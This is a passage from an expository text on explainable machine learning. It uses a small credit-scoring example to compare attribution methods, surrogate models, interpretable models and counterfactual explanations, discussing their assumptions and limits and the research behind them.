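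Here f is the class score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. The choice of baseline also affects these scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero because the factor in front of the integral is zero.

Other methods alter the gradient in different ways. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at a late layer, which makes a much coarser map. In a 2026 system for recognising Bangla sign language, each cell of the Grad-CAM map covered 16 by 16 pixels, too large to separate the fingers.

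The small lender example shows how these methods relate to Shapley values. If its three facts can vary smoothly between 0 and 1 instead of being yes or no, integrated gradients from the all-zero baseline give +20, −25 and −15, the same as the Shapley values. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods which obey the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so the match is not a complete coincidence. The plain gradient at the refused applicant is +20 for the income, −40 for the missed payment and −30 for the move. These numbers don't add up to her 20-point shortfall from the baseline, but the last two show how many points she would gain by removing either adverse fact alone. They also distinguish the lender's rule from the additive one.

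### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result about this kind of failure in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They showed that when an attribution method is complete and linear, someone who uses it to infer how a model behaves may do no better than random guessing. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

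A score that depends on income in euros shows why. Suppose income contributes its own points, separately from everything else. SHAP then gives income an attribution equal to its points at the applicant's level minus its average points across the baseline group. If these are 20 and 10, her attribution is +10. Of two scoring curves that share these values, one might rise to 25 points at a slightly higher income, while the other might fall to 15. The attribution is +10 for both, so it cannot show whether a raise would help her. This example needs a feature with more than a few possible values so that the curve can bend. The yes-or-no lender can therefore illustrate the theorem but does not fall under it.

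The result covers two of the main reasons for wanting attributions. One is to find recourse, meaning a change that an affected person could make to get a better decision. The other is to find spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a worst-case result, which shows that such methods can fail but not how often they fail on the models that banks and hospitals use. The result does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere and can be worked out from an attribution and its baseline. Nor does it apply to gradients if the question concerns only a very small change. Anyone with access to the model can also query it repeatedly while changing the input in question. Two extra runs of the lender's formula would answer the applicant's question, which the attributions could not do.

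A 2026 preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, argues that if features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument relies on there being several models that fit the data about equally well but rank the features differently. Proof-checking software has verified that the conclusion follows from the stated axioms, but this doesn't guarantee that the axioms fit a given bank's model.

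### When the methods disagree

Even on the small lender, two methods disagree. By size, the Shapley values rank the missed payment first and income second, while the gradient ranks the move second and income last. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at American companies about such conflicts. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They objected when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but hardly minded differences in the raw numbers, because nearly all of them thought these were not comparable between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy weigh in favour of a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

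Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on real data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger for a German credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. The rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

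The same researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 percent of the time and gradient times input, a simpler relative of integrated gradients, only 7 percent. About a third of their stated reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is worrying because it favors explanations that seem plausible, so people will reject an explanation that exposes a strange rule in favor of one that hides it.

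Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The samples are small and the explanations shown were from 2022, but the answers are consistent with the lack of any agreed standard.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often. But agreement would not prove the explanations right, since two methods can agree on the attributions for both the additive rule and the lender's rule.

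### Testing saliency maps

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photo might do so whatever the classifier had learned, however convincing it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checked how the maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct ones. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same explanation as one trained on the real diagnoses, that explanation cannot be showing the link between scan and diagnosis.

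Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely. Someone who looked only at the picture could have missed the change.

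These verdicts became less final when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight-randomisation results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passed its tests, which used images with two objects where only one determined the label, so that a good map had a specific region to highlight.

By 2026 researchers were still using the randomisation test, mostly as one check among several, and the results varied with the model and the method. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 apple images. After the final classifier was randomised, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad, so much of the SmoothGrad map came from the structure of the image. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the SplitLRP method produced almost identical maps after the last three layers were randomised.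 But *GNN-VIEW* (2026) reports that gradient-based attributions did well on the test in a weather model, including for a forecast of Hurricane Laura.

Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the trained weights. To find out whether the map marks the right pixels, researchers often cover or reveal parts of the image in order of their scores on the map and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports such a test on 200 images of hands. Grad-CAM's maps spread over the whole hand and beyond, while those from a variant, Grad-CAM++, were confined to the fingers. When the network was given only the area that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97 percent on average. The network had been using the whole hand, so Grad-CAM's maps were more faithful.

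Covering tests also have a baseline problem, because something has to replace the covered pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the results depend on the replacement, on the size of the covered patches, and on whether the test tracks the model's confidence in the predicted diagnosis or the true one. Better models may not solve this either, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks did not reliably produce maps that fell more accurately on the object.

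### What attributions can answer

In reply to much of this criticism, Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually makes no sense, because each rests on its own assumptions about the baseline and the absent features. Stating those assumptions turns an argument about facts into a choice about modelling. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions.

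This is a fair defence of attributions as a way to account for a score. The refused applicant's +20, −25 and −15 add up to the difference between her score and that of someone with none of the three facts, and the method for splitting the joint deduction treats both facts alike. A data scientist who finds that much of a score comes from the colour of the application form has reason to investigate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks on a model.

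Attributions can also help show that a model uses a forbidden fact. With exact Shapley values and marginal filling, a feature the model never uses always gets zero, so a nonzero number for race proves that race affects the output for at least some of the people in the comparison. It does not prove that race made a difference to this applicant. The woman with a guarantor got −5 for her move, although the move could not have changed her score. Nor does a zero prove that race had no effect, as the example of her guarantor shows.

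The defence is weaker when the numbers go to someone who did not choose the assumptions. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier research in which even data scientists poorly understood such tools, and a loan applicant is unlikely to ask how the lender filled in the absent features. If the lender sends her −15 for the move, it should at least tell her whom it compared her with, and that the number is not what she would gain if the move were removed from her file.

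## Simplified stand-in models and models built to be readable

A stand-in model is a simple model that researchers fit to the outputs of a complex one, so that people can read it in place of the original. Unlike a list of attributions, people can run it on new cases. The refused applicant could enter different facts and see how its output changes, although the lender's own model might treat those facts differently. Some researchers think the lender should have used a simple model in the first place.

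### Fitting a simple model around one case

The best-known method for making stand-ins is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The program needs no access to the inside of the original model, only the ability to query it. To explain one prediction, it goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from an email or greying out patches of a photo.
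2. It runs the original model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. It fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

In symbols, the program looks for the simple model g that makes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the original model, z runs over the altered copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit of ten features. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

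For the small lender, it is easiest to start by giving all eight kinds of applicant equal weight. The straight-line formula that fits their scores best is

stand-in score = 57.5 + 20 × (steady income) − 15 × (recent move) − 25 × (missed payment)

This formula accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in the real scores, and each of its eight scores is off by 7.5 points. With the threshold at 60, it gets seven of the eight decisions right. It gets the wrong result for the applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no recent move, whom the stand-in refuses with 52.5 points but the lender approves with 60. The refused applicant would be in this position if she had not moved, so the stand-in is wrong about a case she is very likely to ask about. Like the Shapley values, a straight line has to split the joint 30-point deduction between the two facts.

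LIME itself would give more weight to the applicants most like her. If the weight halves with each fact that differs from hers, the missed payment costs 30 points and the move 20, but the stand-in still refuses the applicant without the move, at about 53 points. If the weight falls so steeply that only she and the three applicants who differ from her in one fact matter, the formula becomes

stand-in score = 80 + 20 × (steady income) − 30 × (recent move) − 40 × (missed payment)

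The stand-in now matches the lender's scores for those four people exactly. But it gives 100 points to someone with a steady income and neither problem, whom the lender scores at 70. Whoever sets σ therefore decides which what-if questions people can answer correctly using the stand-in.

In a real system, the altered copies are also a random sample, so two runs can give different numbers for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues do acknowledge that if a model classifies sepia photos as "retro", no selection of patches will explain this, because the colour is everywhere. They add that if a model's output changes very irregularly even close to the case, there may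 be no straight line that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user.

"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier", which introduced LIME, tested the method's faithfulness on readable classifiers that used at most ten words from each product review. LIME found more than 90 percent of those words on average. This is good evidence that it identifies the right features, but it doesn't show that the weights it gives them are right.

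They also ran the experiment behind the story of the wolves and the snow, deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing the LIME explanations, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. In another case, LIME showed that a classifier with 94 percent accuracy was separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity partly by the word "Posting" in the message headers.

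A rough stand-in was good enough in both cases, because a data scientist looking for faults needs only one suspicious feature to start investigating. But an applicant who wants to know whether she would have been approved without the move needs accurate numbers.

### Rules and trees

In 2018, the same three researchers proposed Anchors, which replaces the weighted sum with an if-then rule. The program looks for a few facts about the case that it can hold fixed while changing the others and almost always get the same output. The rule's coverage is the share of all cases it applies to, and its precision is the share of those cases that get the same output.

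For the refused applicant, the rule would be "if there is a missed payment and a recent move, refuse". This rule is right whether or not the applicant has a steady income, so its precision is 100 percent, and it covers two of the eight kinds of applicant. A shorter rule that mentions only the missed payment, like the one in the lender's misleading letter, would cover four kinds, but with a precision of 75 percent. The longer rule is more accurate about her than the first straight line was, and she can see from it that her income could not have changed the decision. But it doesn't cover applicants who haven't moved recently, so she can't tell whether she would have been approved without the move.

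A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can stand in for the whole model. Developers run the original model on many cases and train the tree to reproduce its outputs. Three questions are enough for the lender:

- Does she have a steady income? If not, refuse.
- Has she missed a payment? If not, approve.
- Has she recently moved? If so, refuse, and otherwise approve.

This tree matches all eight decisions but leaves out the scores. If the developers keep only the first question and approve everyone with a steady income, the tree still matches seven of the eight, the same as the equal-weight straight line. The shortened tree is wrong only about the refused applicant. A lender could correctly report "88 percent agreement" for both stand-ins, but neither the refused applicant nor a regulator could tell from that figure which applicants they misdescribe. With hundreds of features,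 a tree may also have to grow too large to read in order to match the original.

### Approximation or substitution

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares stand-ins with the simplified models that scientists use. Newton's physics is good enough for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers can rely on it because they know where it fails. Similarly, a person can trust a stand-in only if she knows where it matches the original, where it doesn't, and where nobody has checked.

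With that information, a stand-in can be more useful than an explanation of a single decision, because people can use it to answer their own what-if questions. A loan officer who knew that the steep straight line holds for changes to one fact could safely use it to advise the applicant about the move alone. If she didn't know this, she may take an explanation of one small part of the model as assurance about the whole model, as Mittelstadt and colleagues point out. They complain that researchers seldom test where their approximations stop being accurate.

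Legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) make a harsher criticism in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that lawmakers ask for the reasons behind an automated decision but get an account produced afterwards, which may have little to do with those reasons. They call the methods "insincere-by-design". Different explanations can also match the same system equally well. The equal-weight straight line and the one-question tree agree with the lender equally often, but the line attributes the refusal mostly to the missed payment, while the tree ignores it and would have approved her. Babic and Cohen add that people need the actual reasons to judge whether blame or resentment is justified. A company with something to hide can also make such an account deliberately misleading.

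Calling a stand-in model insincere seems too strong when a data scientist knowingly uses it as an approximation and is given its error rate. The charge is fair when a lender copies the stand-in's numbers into a refusal letter as the reasons for the decision, because the applicant has no way of knowing that there are two models and that the letter describes the wrong one.

### Models readable from the start

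In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should stop using stand-ins for important decisions and use models that people can understand without one. She argues that an explanation of a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. And if explanations are right 90 percent of the time, a person who receives one cannot know whether hers is right. The lender's three-question tree illustrates the first point, since it makes the same eight decisions as the formula and the lender could simply use it instead.

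Rudin also objects that a stand-in may predict the outputs well from the wrong features. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that the scores depended on race. In Rudin's view, COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. She would call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

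Her alternatives include short rule lists. A program called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest
- otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

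Rudin reports that a short rule list produced by CORELS had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A short list also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

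Scorecards are another readable type of model. Rudin shows one that predicts arrest within three years of release, in which each of five lines adds or subtracts one point. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for violating a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of 2 points corresponds to a risk of 73.1 percent. A program chose both the lines and the points, although scorecards look like something a doctor or parole officer might have drawn up by hand.

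Additive models are more flexible. Each feature has its own curve, and the model adds up the curves' values. A curve for age might rise slowly until 60 and steeply afterwards, and a doctor can check it without looking at the others. When the features are yes-or-no facts, each curve becomes a single number. The best additive model of the lender's scores is therefore the equal-weight straight line, with the same 7.5-point errors. To avoid these errors, developers often add terms for pairs of features. With one added term for the missed payment and the move together, the model reproduces the lender's formula exactly.

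That formula is itself a readable model. It is still nonintuitive, but the applicant at least knows which rule to object to.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin calls the common belief that readable models predict less well a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' predictive performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and interpreting the results helped the team find and correct problems in the data. She also writes that she has never come across an important application that required a black box. This is the experience of one researcher who specialises in readable models, so it needs support from wider comparisons.

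*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared additive models with two methods that combine many decision trees, using ten datasets from fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance. On average, the best additive models did about as well as the tree methods.

More recent figures show how much depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several kinds of model on six datasets, including one on bike rentals and one on diabetes:

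| Type of model | Error on bike rentals (lower is better) | Score on diabetes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| additive, single features only | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| additive, with pairs of features | 49.4 | 0.831 |
| Koike's simplified pairs | 66.0 | 0.824 |

The diabetes score is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. All the models score about equally well, so a clinic would lose almost nothing by choosing the simplest. For the bike rentals, letting a model use pairs of features halves the error. But Koike finds that the curves for these pairs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's own model restricts each pair to one smooth hill or valley, which keeps about two-thirds of the improvement. So even among models that researchers call readable,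 extra simplicity can reduce accuracy.

The largest recent comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting amounts, additive models and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, there was no stable ranking, so a lender would have to try several types. Models designed to be especially short took much longer to train. The comparison includes only readable models, so it doesn't show whether they are less accurate than black boxes. Billa and colleagues regard *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence against such a trade-off.

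Readable models are sometimes less accurate. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of readability into them without losing accuracy. Babic and Cohen, who also prefer readable models, expect a real loss of accuracy in some medical uses and want the people who choose the model to acknowledge that loss openly.

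Given this evidence, anyone who wants a lender to use a black box on a table of applicants should have to justify it. It is much less clear whether the same applies to a hospital that analyses scans. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain important decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This requirement would be easier to adopt, and the reports would provide evidence needed to apply the ban.

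Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take a lot of computing and expert time to build, and that many organisations lack analysts who know how to build them. Rudin also notes that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a rule list short enough for customers to copy and use themselves.

### Whether people benefit from seeing the model

Even an accurate, readable model may not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model with two features, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw one with eight features. Half of each group could see the numbers inside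 the model. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the predictions were practically the same in all four conditions and only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model were in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed its predictions no more closely, even though on ordinary apartments participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price unchanged.

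The researchers also included apartments that the model would overprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the model's numbers corrected this mistake less than those who could not, so their estimates were worse. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

In a third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Those with the visible model were no worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with the visible model again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when the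 warning was shown.

These participants were laypeople using one linear model for one task, so loan officers or doctors might behave differently. Given the results, a bank that gives its staff a readable model could still take the easy precautions of asking for the officer's own judgement first and flagging unusual cases. The visible model also helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues design the three-bathroom apartment. They read the coefficients and noticed how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price, which would have taken much more work to discover with a black box.

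## Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. This suits a refused applicant who only wants to know what would have got her the loan, and who may have no use for even a readable model. The best-known proposal is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if her income had been £45,000.

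Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Such an account might not be possible, since networks already had more than ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in working memory. Companies also resist disclosing it. A counterfactual avoids both problems. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted that an explanation of this form can be enough.

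According to *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), Martens and Provost had already used counterfactuals in 2014 to explain how software classifies documents. The paper adds that a counterfactual identifies a cause of the system's decision, which is easier to establish than a cause in the outside world. An applicant can learn that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, without learning whether moving makes borrowers default.

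### Finding the nearest different result

To produce a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered version of the person's facts that gives the desired output and differs from the real facts as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x stands for the applicant's actual facts, x′ for the altered version, f for the model and y′ for the score she needs. The first term grows as the model's score for x′ moves away from y′, and the distance d grows as x′ moves away from her actual facts. The program finds the x′ with the lowest total, raises λ to make the first term count for more, and repeats both steps until the score is close enough to y′. For a neural network, the program can search with the same method that was used in training, adjusting the inputs instead of the weights.

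The small lender has so few kinds of applicant that a list can replace the search. For the refused applicant, who scores 30, it looks like this:

| Change to her facts | Facts changed | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no recent move | 1 | 60 | approve |
| no missed payment | 1 | 70 | approve |
| no steady income | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| no recent move and no missed payment | 2 | 70 | approve |

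Either of two changes alone would reverse the refusal, whereas under the additive rule with the same Shapley values neither would have been enough. The lender can truthfully write that it would have approved her if she had not moved, or that it would have approved her if she had not missed a payment. She would conclude from the first letter that the lender distrusts people who move, and from the second that it distrusts people who pay late. If distance is measured by the number of changed facts, both alternatives are equally close to her actual application, and the lender chooses which one to give her.

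The choice of y′ can determine which change the formula favours without anyone noticing. If y′ is 60, the lowest score that earns approval, the formula favours the move, because removing the missed payment gives a score of 70 and the squared term treats the extra 10 points as an error. If y′ is 70, the formula favours removing the missed payment.

### What counts as near

Most models also use amounts, such as income and years in a job, and the program needs a way to compare a change in one with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues suggest

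d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features and MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the middle value of feature k. A change of £1,000 therefore counts for less if incomes in the data vary widely. The formula also tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes the result easier to put into a sentence. They call it a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

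They tested several distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. One student had a predicted score below the average, and the program looked for the nearest record with an average one:

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| her or his actual record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
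| squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Every row uses the same network and the same student. The unscaled version recommends a grade average about twice as high as American colleges normally award, because it treats a few points of grade average as a small change compared with many points on the exam. At first the program also gave students fractional or negative values for race, which the data record as 0 or 1, so the researchers had to restrict it to those two values.

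Scaling by MAD does not work for most yes-or-no facts. If more than half of the applicants give the same answer, the median distance from the middle value is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The small lender could use the standard deviation instead. Suppose half of its applicants have missed a payment and a tenth have recently moved. The standard deviations are then 0.5 and 0.3, so removing the missed payment counts as a change of 1/0.5 = 2 and removing the move as 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3. The lender would tell the applicant about her missed payment because it is the smaller change. In a student town, where the two proportions might be reversed, a lender with the same scoring formula would tell her about the move.

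Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this kind of scaling in general. One lender's data might make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for the applicant to earn more or stay longer. Barocas and colleagues would rather measure distance by the money, effort or time a change would take her, but this differs from person to person and the lender usually does not know it.

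### From explanation to recourse

A true counterfactual may offer no recourse, because the person may be unable to make the change it names. The refused applicant cannot undo a missed payment or her recent move, but she can wait until the move is no longer recent. If the lender wants to give her useful advice, it should mention the move. The statement about the payment is still useful if the lender's record of it is wrong.

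*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) builds this distinction into the search. Its program looks for the lowest-cost action that would reverse the decision, choosing only from a list of actions that this person can take. The list excludes changes to age, for example, and lets people gain a doctorate but not lose one. For linear models, the program either finds the lowest-cost action or proves that no action on the list would reverse the decision. An ordinary search for counterfactuals cannot prove this, because it may miss an action that exists.

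The threshold alone can determine whether people have recourse. If missed payments stay on file forever, anyone with a missed payment can score at most 60 with the small lender. They can still be approved if they have a steady income and wait until any move is no longer recent. If the lender raised its threshold to 65, they could never get a loan from it, even with the same scoring formula.

Ustun and colleagues found similar effects in real credit data. They trained several models on the records of 30,000 people, varying only how strongly the training penalized the use of many features. The error rate changed little, but the models with the weakest penalty gave everyone a route to approval, while stronger penalties left some people without one. Among people who had a route, the median person had to change a feature by at least 20 percentiles under the weakest penalty and by at least 39 under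 a strong one. The researchers traced the missing routes to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one that recorded recent defaults.

Another test used training data that left out everyone under 35. The median young adult then had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 when the training data included young people. A lender that checks only its error rate could miss both problems.

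"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" proposes sending refused applicants a "flipset", a list of combinations of changes, each of which would lead to approval. Some of the flipsets for a German credit dataset include getting a telephone. Getting one might well raise an applicant's score, but it is hard to see how it would make them more likely to repay. Flipsets help applicants, and they also show the lender where people could game its model.

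### When one change causes another

When the lender says it would have approved the applicant if she had not moved, it assumes that everything else about her stays the same. Suppose she moved to take the job that gives her a steady income. Without the move, she would have had no steady income, her score would have been 50 − 10 = 40, and the lender would still have refused her. The lender's statement describes the formula correctly but is wrong about what would have happened to her.

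Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against treating counterfactuals as recommended actions, because a counterfactual tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". They propose searching instead for the smallest set of actions needed, taking each action's consequences into account before checking whether the decision changes.

Barocas and colleagues describe a case where this also matters for future plans. A lender might give one point per €1,000 of annual income and two points per year in the current job, and approve applicants who score at least 50. Someone who earns €36,000 and has been in her job for six years scores 48. The nearest counterfactual is an income of €38,000. If she finds a new job at €40,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls to 40. If she stays for another year and gets a raise of only €1,000, she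 reaches 37 + 14 = 51 and gets the loan. Advice to earn €2,000 more would therefore mislead her if she changed jobs and overstate the raise she needs if she stayed.

A lender can foresee such effects only if it knows how the facts in people's lives depend on each other. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarises a proof that no method can guarantee recourse without a full causal model, which specifies which facts affect which and exactly how. A weaker method requires only knowledge of which facts affect which, but it can only make approval likely.

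Wachter and colleagues left causes out deliberately. They considered it extremely challenging for a lender to build an accurate causal model and explain it to laypeople, and unnecessary for someone who is checking her file for mistakes. Treating the facts as independent is reasonable when she disputes her data. If a clerk has recorded a move that never happened, correcting the entry changes nothing else in her life, and her score does rise to 60. The same assumption is risky when she plans her next year, because changing one fact may change others.

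### Advice that outlives the model

Following advice takes time, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, for example after a recession or when borrowers change their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Suppose the small lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her without the recent move. She waits until the move no longer counts and reapplies with 60 points. If the updated model has a threshold of 65, the lender refuses her again, even though she followed its advice.

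As Barocas and colleagues report, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. An applicant who makes the stated change would get the loan, even if the model had changed since. This could be expensive for a lender if a recession has made its old criteria too generous. But without any guarantee, the applicant bears the whole risk of a change in the model that she can neither foresee nor influence. A promise with an expiry date seems a fair compromise, and the lender could print the date in the letter.

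Recommending slightly more change than the minimum would also help, as Ustun and colleagues suggest, because applicants may unknowingly change some other feature in a way that counts against them. The extra change would also protect them against small updates to the model.

### What the letter leaves out

The unstated belief that the model will stay the same is one of several that Barocas and colleagues find behind counterfactual explanations. They group these into four assumptions:

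- a change in a feature corresponds to an action in the real world
- the training data are enough to put changes in different features on one scale
- the explanation can ignore decisions in other parts of the person's life
- the model is stable, responds to each feature in one direction only, and gives yes-or-no results

If a lender tells an applicant to lengthen her employment, she would be foolish to stay in her job when she needs a new one for its health insurance. But if the lender advises her to earn more and reduce her debt, but doesn't mention length of employment, she may change jobs without knowing that she will lose points for it.

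People rarely hit a target exactly, so it matters whether going past it helps or hurts them. A model might favour applicants with two to four years in their job and mark down those with five or more. An applicant who overshot the recommended value could then be worse off. People also care about more than approval, and a counterfactual may lead to a loan at a high interest rate when the applicant wanted a low one. The lender decides which rate the explanation aims for, and Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the most profitable one.

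A lender that concentrates on changes people can make may hide the effect of traits they can't change. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for two black students both included changing their race to white. Wachter and colleagues treat such a result as evidence that the model's decision about that person depends on race. They add that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. A filter for actionable changes would remove race from every letter, and applicants might believe that the outcome had been under their control. To avoid this, a lender could run the search twice, once with the filter to advise the applicant and once without it for whoever checks the model for discrimination.

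### More answers and better ones

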